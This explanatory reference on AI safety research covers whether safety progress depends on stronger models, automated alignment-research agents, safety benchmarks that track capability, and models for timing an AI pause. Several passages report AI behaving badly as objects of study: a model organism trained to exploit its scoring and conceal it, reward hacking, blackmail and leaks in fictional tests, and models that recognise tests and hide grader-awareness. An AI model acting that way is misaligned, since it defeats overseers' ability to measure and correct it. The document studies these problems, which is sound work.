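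Experiments on small models can give misleading results, but other researchers can afford to check them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model of 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, which then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time. The apparent cure had depended largely on the difference in length. Researchers could just as easily make this mistake with a frontier model.

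Safety researchers call a model with a deliberately created flaw a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Methods tested on such models can be useful on real products. In 2025, four teams competed to find the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that methods from this exercise later informed audits of production models. They do not say how much the methods helped, but they thought the model useful enough to build a version that anyone can download.

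Emergent misalignment suggests that researchers depend on strong models more for discovering failures than for studying them.

### AI agents as safety researchers

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's flawed answers and measuring how much of its ability the strong model still shows. They score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one to 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

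*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that work on this problem by proposing ideas, running experiments and building on the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, far more than two people could in a week. The student model had 4 billion parameters and its teacher half a billion, so the agents were much more capable than the models they studied.

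Anthropic followed this with a broader experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems to fix, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they tried to improve had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results.

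Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, a method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The team combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

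The best method for each of the ten problems closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. That supports doing safety research on weak models, but even the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

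For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the humans could not. The agents' winning scores were also the best of about 150 attempts per problem, so some of those scores were probably lucky.

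The methods did not always generalise. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. In a separate run, the team made agents look for more novel methods, and the method they found for sycophancy did worse than the usual one in long test conversations. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because Højmark and colleagues found that this kind of training can make models worse.

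Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could help align one slightly stronger than itself. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This modestly supports using well-tested models to align their successors, as Belrose proposed in 2023. But the difference in capability was small, and Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

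Agents do much worse on tasks that have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. One question, from a paper partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a certain type of model receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

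The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help, but the papers failed because of the agents' poor judgement. The agent working on personas planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. When automatic reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre".

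The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the authors. In one, on emergent misalignment, an agent trained a model only on the style of misaligned answers, and the misbehaviour did not spread to other subjects. Repeating one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

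The agents in both experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so model strength can't explain why Chen's agents succeeded and Kirgis's failed. Chen's agents could use benchmarks to check within the hour whether an idea worked, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Some safety problems are like the ones Chen's agents worked on, because people have already identified a failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or so rare that no benchmark exists.

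These results support the dependence claim as it applies to AI labour. The models of 2023 could not have done this work, and stronger models may be able to take on the open-ended research that Opus 4.8 handled badly. But a slowdown would leave existing agents in place, and they can already improve small models cheaply. Chen's team paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

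Faster capability growth might not help safety research catch up. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each experiment could take days instead of half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### When safety scores measure capability

People can overestimate how much safety research gains from stronger models if their safety tests partly measure capability. For example, a more capable model may score higher on a truthfulness test just because it knows more facts. Its developer could then report progress on safety without having done any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many popular safety benchmarks partly measure capability.

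The researchers gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on the main pattern in its results across tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. The table gives some of their results for chat models. A higher score on any of the benchmarks means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved less safely.

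| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
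| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than many capability tests do with each other. The result could also depend on the formula used. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy across language models, and another had a correlation of 0.96.

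Ren's results suggest that the way people measured alignment partly explains why it looked as hard to separate from capability as Belrose thought. The benchmarks most closely tied to capability mainly tested what models knew or understood, and a model can get better at recognising what is right without becoming more inclined to do it. Sycophancy is a tendency in behaviour, and it was worse in the more capable models of 2024. That supports the dependence claim in a different way, because researchers with only the weakest models would have underestimated the problem.

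Later studies have found no single trend. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that more capable models are generally safer when they use a computer for long tasks, although its safety rate excludes runs in which the model failed to carry out the task.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at several safety tests together. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those that knew more were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the team expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though this change may have been due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks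 also disappeared when the number of models rose from 7 to 18. Claims about how safety varies with capability are therefore unreliable if they are based on only a handful of models.

Weak models can also seem safe because they are incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang's team examined, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. A stronger model that succeeds at the same task will score worse, even if it is no more willing to do harm. Researchers could mistake the worse score for an alignment failure that only strong models have.

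Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores could differ greatly in safety, depending on which company made them. Comparing models from different companies therefore mixes the effect of capability with the effect of each company's safety training. Højmark compared versions from one training run, which avoids much of this problem and so gives better evidence about capability training than a ranking of finished products.

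### Models that recognise tests

Stronger models may be harder to study even when they have more failures to find. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognise that a conflict between a grader and a user is a test. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the setup and wrote code in the style the user wanted instead of the style the grader preferred. A researcher who looked only at the code would have concluded that the model wasn't reward-seeking. The team picked these examples as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens.

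Models don't always reveal when they are thinking about a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written output had mentioned. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

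Researchers can't learn much about this problem from weak models, but they also can't assume they will learn more from each new generation. Højmark's team taught models false beliefs through training instead of stating them in a prompt, partly so that the models would not recognise the test. The team isn't sure this method will keep working. A more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide the behaviour the team was trying to measure, in which case today's models would be easier to study than their successors.

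## When does slowing capability progress leave less safety progress?

A slowdown changes how long researchers spend with weak and strong AI systems, so its effect on safety progress depends on how much they learn from each and how fast. The toy model below, which is original to this reference, illustrates this. Its round numbers are for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

Let K be the capability of the best AI systems and S the stock of safety knowledge. Both start at zero. Without a slowdown, K rises by one point a year, and AI becomes dangerous when K reaches 10. A slowdown does harm if it leaves S lower when K reaches 10 than it would otherwise have been. Whether it does depends on what determines dS/dt, the units of safety knowledge researchers gain per year.

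### If only new capability teaches anything

Suppose that researchers learn something from every advance in capability, learn it at once, and then have nothing to do until the next advance. Then

dS/dt = c × dK/dt

where c is the knowledge that one point of capability brings. Adding up over time gives S = cK, so researchers have 10c units when AI becomes dangerous. It makes no difference whether the climb took ten years or one, or whether a long pause interrupted it.

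This is the most extreme form of the dependence claim. Belrose came close to it when she argued that researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4. The claim makes a weaker case against slowing AI than it might seem to, because it implies that an overhang is harmless to safety research. If it is true, the research gains nothing from a pause and loses nothing in a rebound. Anyone who thinks a rebound would hurt safety research must believe that the research takes time.

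### If stronger AI speeds up research

Now suppose researchers learn continuously, and learn faster when AI is more capable:

dS/dt = 1 + K

The 1 stands for work that doesn't need capable AI, such as some theory. K stands for what stronger systems add, as objects of study or as research assistants. Researchers gain one unit a year when K = 0 and ten when K = 9. By any date, S equals the number of years passed plus the area under a graph of capability over time.

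With steady growth, that gives 10 + 50 = 60 units when K reaches 10.

Safety research does very badly in RobertM's example, where capability stays flat for nine years and then jumps ten points. Researchers gain 9 units in the nine years at K = 0 and 6 more in the final year, when K averages 5, for a total of 15. If capability instead resumes at its old rate after the same nine-year pause, they end up with 9 + 60 = 69 units. The rebound accounts for the entire difference of 54 units.

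A pause close to the dangerous level is much safer. Researchers have 40 units by the time K reaches 8. If developers pause there for two years, researchers gain another 2 × 9 = 18. Suppose K then grows by g points a year. The last two points take 2/g years, during which researchers gain an average of ten units a year, so the total is

58 + 20/g

That is more than 60 unless g is above 10, so the pause does harm only if developers cover the last two points more than ten times as fast as before, in under ten and a half weeks instead of two years.

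AI Impacts asked how much better two years of smooth progress would be than two years of none followed by an instant jump to the same level. In this version of the toy model, the smooth path is better by 2 units out of 60. A pause of P years followed by an instant return to the old trend loses P²/2 units, which is the area of the triangle between the flat line and the rising one. The loss grows quickly with the length of the pause, from half a unit for one year to 12.5 units for five.

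Halving the growth rate for the whole climb doubles S to 120, because researchers have twice as long at every level. But this would probably require cutting the compute used for capability research by much more than half. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When companies cut the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only to 22.1 months. This is partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and partly because compute keeps growing, so a slower company has more of it at each later stage.

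The amount of safety progress also depends on the capability level at which the extra time comes. Halving the growth rate adds ten years, spread evenly over all levels. If all ten years came at K = 9, researchers would finish with 160 units instead of 120. Lifland and colleagues criticise a constant cap on the share of compute used for AI research for this reason. They write that most of the extra time would come at relatively low capability, "the opposite of what we want".

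Capability grows steadily in the toy model, which may also overstate how much time researchers would get with strong systems. In Gan's scenario, AI research speeds up as AI improves, and the second half of the capability range takes only about 3 of the 18 months.

### If each level has only so much to teach

Researchers might instead exhaust what AI of a given strength can teach them. Let cK be everything that AI up to capability K could teach, and suppose researchers work through the remainder at a rate r:

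dS/dt = r(cK − S)

The shortfall, cK − S, is what researchers could have learned but haven't yet. If capability grows by g points a year, new systems add cg to the shortfall each year, while research removes r times the current shortfall. The two balance when the shortfall is cg/r. If c, g and r all equal 1, safety knowledge stays one unit below what is possible, so researchers have about 9 of a possible 10 units when AI becomes dangerous. Halving g eventually halves the shortfall, which stays at that level for as long as the slowdown lasts.

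During a pause of P years, researchers catch up, and the shortfall shrinks to e^(−rP) times its original size. If capability then jumps back to its old trend, it brings P years of unlearned material at once, which is rP times the original shortfall. The pause and the rebound together multiply the shortfall by

e^(−rP) + rP

This is above 1 for a pause of any length. With r = 1, a one-year pause followed by a full rebound leaves the shortfall 1.37 times as large as before, and a three-year pause leaves it about three times as large.

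If progress doesn't rebound, a one-year pause cuts the shortfall to 37% of its original size. But the shortfall grows again once capability starts to rise, and three years later it is back to 97%. A pause that ends well before the dangerous level therefore achieves almost nothing, even without a rebound. Under the rule dS/dt = 1 + K, by contrast, an early pause adds permanently to knowledge.

A partial rebound can leave researchers better or worse off. Right after a one-year pause with r = 1, they are better off if less than 63% of the lost progress returns at once. After a three-year pause, the break-even point is 32%. It is lower for longer pauses because researchers learn most of what they can in the first year or two, while the amount of capability progress that could return keeps growing.

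If current models are an almost endless source of insight, as Amodei describes them, r is low. With r = 0.2, researchers would need five years to learn 63% of what remained. A one-year pause then cuts the shortfall by 18% if there is no rebound, and raises it by less than 2% if the rebound is complete. So if Amodei is right, a short pause risks little even if capability catches up completely. A long pause risks more. At the same r, a five-year pause followed by a complete rebound would again leave the shortfall 1.37 times as large.

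### Pausing early or late

The table compares a two-year pause at the start with one at K = 8, using the rule dS/dt = 1 + K. Without a pause, researchers would make 60 units of safety progress. After the pause, capability grows at the rate shown until it returns to its old trend or reaches 10.

| Growth after the pause | S after a pause at K = 0 | S after a pause at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 62 | 78 |
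| 1.25 times the old rate | 50 | 74 |
| Twice the old rate | 56 | 68 |
| Ten times the old rate | 58 | 60 |
| Instant return to trend | 58 | 58 |

The late pause gains far more than the early pause if there is no rebound, and it loses no more if the rebound is complete. The early pause does harm at every faster rate in the table, and the slowest rebound does the most harm. AI becomes dangerous in year ten whether capability returns to trend quickly or slowly, so a slow return only means that researchers spend longer working with weaker systems.

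Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* gives several reasons to expect time near the dangerous level of capability to be worth more than earlier time. Researchers have stronger models to work with and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. The field is larger, and governments are more likely to be trying to address the risk. These reasons favour pausing at the last safe moment, though many of the advantages depend on people noticing that they are near that level.

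A more detailed model mostly favours pausing early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that pauses for a year during an 18-month rise in capability, moves its capability-research compute to safety work, then resumes its original path at the original pace. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That figure and the 18 months come from an illustrative example by Lifland and colleagues, so Gan's results are also illustrative.

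Gan finds that the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the rise in capability. If half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete over that rise, the best date moves only to month 2.1, and the benefit of waiting is negligible. Waiting clearly helps only if both happen. The best start is then month 9.2, when a pause cuts the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. By Gan's equations, AI has covered less than a fifth of the capability range by month 9.2, so even this pause comes early in the rise.

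Gan's model and the toy model give different results mainly because safety knowledge matters at different times in each. In the toy model, only the knowledge available at K = 10 matters. In Gan's, catastrophe can happen at any point as capability rises, so knowledge gained early protects people throughout. Gan also makes safety research depend much less on capability. Its productivity at most triples, while in the toy model researchers learn eleven times as fast at the end as at the start. Gan took the idea of rising productivity from a 2026 model by Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more. Someone who thinks nearly all useful safety research needs near-dangerous systems should therefore put less weight on Gan's preference for early pauses.

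The best case for pausing earlier may be that nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between K = 0 and K = 10, and that progress doesn't rebound. A two-year pause planned for K = 8 would gain 18 units if it came in time, but it has an 80% chance of coming too late, so the average gain is 3.6 units. Planning the pause for K = 4.5 gives the highest average gain, about 6 units. An immediate pause is certain to come in time, but it gains only 2 units.

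*Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes further. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were the earliest possible one. In the toy model, this rule gives up a lot of learning for certainty. That could still be the right choice, because being late might mean extinction, which the average number of units gained doesn't capture.

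Other arguments concern whether people could carry out a late pause. In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Grace points out that nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide to, so it would become more dangerous before it stopped. She also expects one pause to make later pauses much easier. A commenter replied that people could build most of the mechanisms for a pause without using them, and that the main obstacle is that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon.

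Tom Davidson, who studies the speed of AI takeoff, worries that an early pause could make a later one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Stein-Perlman thinks gaining time now mostly doesn't use up the chance to gain more later. The exception is that a leading company can use up its lead only once, and a temporary ban on the largest training runs would let its rivals catch up. An early pause that held everyone back equally would avoid this problem.

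### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model treats waiting as safe, which is doubtful if existing AI systems are dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more generally in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, standing still isn't perfectly safe, and further development can reduce risk by producing solutions sooner. In Gan's scenario, a short pause reduces risk only if it starts before about month 16.7, even when capability-research compute moves to safety work. After that, the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the climb in capability remains, that each extra month adds more risk than new knowledge removes.

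Counting this danger can also make a rebound look good. Gan considers a case in which safety research yields nothing, compute keeps growing during an initial one-year pause, and the company then uses all the available compute. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the company spends the pause with a fairly safe system and then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. Gan acknowledges that if fast advances are disproportionately risky, catching up could add risk, which is what people who raise the overhang objection fear.

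Safety research can also raise capability, which the equations leave out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some of its developers worked on it for safety reasons, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. In the 2023 comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought simpler training on good example conversations would have worked about as well.

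In the toy model, losing 16 weeks at K = 0 reduces safety progress by 0.3 units, which a useful safety method could easily make up for. Losing 16 weeks at K = 9 reduces it by about 3 units. If time near the dangerous level really is worth that much more, the side effects of safety research on capability deserve more attention as AI approaches that level.

In the equations, a unit of early knowledge is also worth no more than a unit gained at the last minute. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, suggests that early human work could multiply what AI researchers achieve later, because people need expertise to direct AI systems and judge their output. Suppose the two extra years from a pause at K = 0 made all later research 20% more productive. With no rebound, researchers would finish with 2 + 1.2 × 60 = 74 units instead of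 62, almost as many as after a pause at K = 8. A commenter doubted that human supervision would remain the bottleneck for long, and expected better methods of overseeing AI to help more. Researchers can work on those methods now too, so this objection is only a weak reason to wait.

### How fast the rebound would have to be

RobertM argues that developers are unlikely to use up an overhang quickly enough to make a pause harmful. For the sake of argument, he grants his opponents' view that safety researchers will make most of their progress with models close to superhuman AI. People who hold this view usually expect the final approach to superhuman AI to be short even without a pause, perhaps a couple of years. A pause would therefore greatly reduce researchers' time with the strongest models only if developers then worked through the overhang in substantially less time than that, within months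 or perhaps a year.

The argument works perfectly if only the final approach to K = 10 matters. Suppose researchers learn nothing until K = 8 and then gain one unit a year. Without a slowdown, K takes two years to go from 8 to 10, so they finish with 2 units. A pause below K = 8 reduces that total only if K then goes from 8 to 10 in less than two years. Developers could go from 0 to 8 in a day without reducing it.

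If weaker systems are also worth studying, keeping the final approach at its normal length isn't enough to prevent a loss of safety progress. Under the rule dS/dt = 1 + K, suppose capability stays at K = 0 for nine years, jumps instantly to 8, and then takes the normal two years to climb from 8 to 10. Researchers gain 9 units during the pause and 20 during the final approach. The total of 29 is less than half of the 60 they would have gained without the pause, because they missed eight years of work with steadily improving systems. For a two-year pause at K = 8, however, RobertM's condition is stricter than necessary. Researchers would gain 18 units during the pause, so the final approach could shrink from two years to about ten and a half weeks before they lost any progress overall.

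If researchers can learn only a limited amount at each capability level, normal growth in the final stretch undoes most of the damage from a short pause. With r = 1, a one-year pause followed by a full rebound leaves the shortfall 37% above normal, but two more years of normal growth reduce the excess to 5%. If the pause lasted nine years, the shortfall would still be about twice its normal size after the same rebound and two years of normal growth.

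RobertM's argument is therefore a good reply to people who think nearly all useful safety research requires near-dangerous AI, because they can't also say that researchers would lose much in a rebound through the lower capability levels. It is weaker against someone who thinks researchers learn steadily from each generation of AI, especially if the proposed pause is early and long.

His other premise is that developers can't use up an overhang very fast. He expects a pause to reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and he thinks many of the remaining steps have to happen in order. A commenter objected that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs and leave most of that investment in place, so the two are largely describing different policies. AI Impacts argues that a very large training run would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of the size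 a year earlier. This is one reason to expect that using up an overhang would take some minimum time even after the narrower pause.

RobertM wrote his argument in August 2023, before AI did much AI research. AI systems doing research could use up an overhang faster, but they would also speed up the last stretch of capability progress if there were no slowdown. If the upper half of the capability range would take only three months anyway, as in Gan's scenario, even an instant rebound could take away at most three months of work with those systems. A pause of a few months within that range could make up for the loss.

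## What do published models say about when to wait?

The toy model counts only safety knowledge, so it leaves out the harms and risks of waiting. People die while a cure is delayed, and civilisation faces other dangers in the meantime. Several authors have weighed these against the safety that a delay could bring. Their answers differ by decades, mostly because they disagree about whose lives count and how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

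### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be best for everyone now alive. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, giving no weight to people who don't exist yet. He adopts this view to see what follows from it, not because he thinks it is the whole of ethics.

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

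His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch lengthens the average life when

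(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a commenter that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. The figure is also of little use for judging a slowdown, since people who slow AI down can still launch it later.

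### How long to wait

Bostrom's next calculation lets people choose the launch date. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let g be the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. After t years, the risk is

p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate is m₁ = 1/1,400. The average remaining life is then

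E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of what remains each year. Waiting then lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year at first. But 2.5% of people die each year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers a person's chance of being saved by about 2 points a year. The gain barely exceeds the loss, and the best wait is only 8.1 months.

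The table gives the best wait for other values.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

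(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, a mistake that a commenter found by redoing the calculation.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, a 50% risk falls to about 1% in 1.7 years, and waiting longer gains little. If it removes only 1% each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the deaths in that year do more than twice as much harm as that reduction prevents. Launching immediately is then best for people now alive, even though it has a 50% chance of killing them all. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety progress is slow but not negligible.

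The dependence claim could therefore support an early launch even without a rebound. If researchers learn almost nothing while capability isn't advancing, g is close to zero during a pause, and people die during the wait while safety barely improves.

Bostrom then adds a 3% yearly discount on future life, a better quality of life after the launch, and an aversion to gambling with one's life. He considers the overall pattern robust. It is fairly robust when the starting risk is 50% and 10% of the risk is removed each year, since the best wait stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years as he adds these refinements. It isn't robust when safety progress is very slow. If safety work removes 0.1% of a 50% risk each year, launching now is best under the original formula. With discounting, the best wait becomes 142 years, and if the quality of life after the launch is also doubled, launching now is best again.

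### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

The model so far assumes that safety work removes the same share of risk every year. Bostrom thinks this work would go faster once AGI exists, because researchers could examine the real system under controlled conditions, change it, and use it to speed up their own work, instead of studying only its precursors. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers use up the easiest improvements.

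In most of his scenarios, safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year before AGI. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate is 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years with AGI therefore remove 48% of the risk, compared with 23% for five years of work before AGI at 5% a year.

The next table is for a scenario in which AGI would normally arrive in five years and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The middle column gives the best pause between AGI's arrival and its launch if nobody can change when it arrives. The last column gives the best launch date if developers can also make AGI arrive sooner.

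| Risk if AGI were launched today | Best pause once AGI exists | Best launch if AGI can come sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.7 years before AGI's normal arrival |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years after |

With a starting risk of 50%, developers would do best to skip the five years of safety work before AGI, then pause for 1.3 years once they have it. They would launch five years sooner, but with a 26% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. A year of waiting leads to about as many deaths before AGI as after it, but the first year of waiting after AGI makes the launch much safer. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 80% or more, developers would do better to keep the five years of earlier safety work.

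In this version of the dependence claim, researchers need AI to reach a certain level, not to keep improving. The case for hurrying depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumes its size and length instead of measuring them. He calculates the best pause for 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and some pause is worthwhile in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the best pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumes safety progress slows down. The experiments with AI agents make a burst plausible for failures that researchers can already measure, but give less reason to expect one on open-ended problems.

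He also assumes that the burst removes the same share of risk no matter how little preparation came before it, so a team that builds AGI tomorrow gets as much from its first 1.3 years with the system as a field that has prepared for 20 years. If people need expertise to direct AI researchers and judge their work, as Gietelink Oldenziel suggests, a field that rushed to AGI would get a smaller burst.

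Hurrying also helps only if developers can stop at the point where they planned to pause. Bostrom writes that any lead the front-runner now has is a few months. A company could perhaps pause for 3.6 months on its own, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably require its rivals to stop too. If they refused, the company would have given up years of safety work by hurrying, without getting the pause.

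Nobody will know the starting risk in advance either, so Bostrom also lets developers run safety tests. The riskier a system is, the more likely it is to fail each test, and developers launch once the results look good enough. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a launch date, though this only helps if they are willing to act on bad results.

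### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's short waits depend heavily on his assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is too high for the next few years, because most people now alive are far from old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a death rate of 0.75%. Putting that rate into Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 20% and 10% of it removed each year, lengthens the best wait from 8.1 months to 11.4 years. This is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But that rate would take decades to reach 2.5%, so the best wait on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably much closer to 11 years than to 8 months.

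Carlsmith also considers how delay would affect civilisation as a whole. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would remove all such risks and end ordinary death, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The reduction needed is about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival, and about 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

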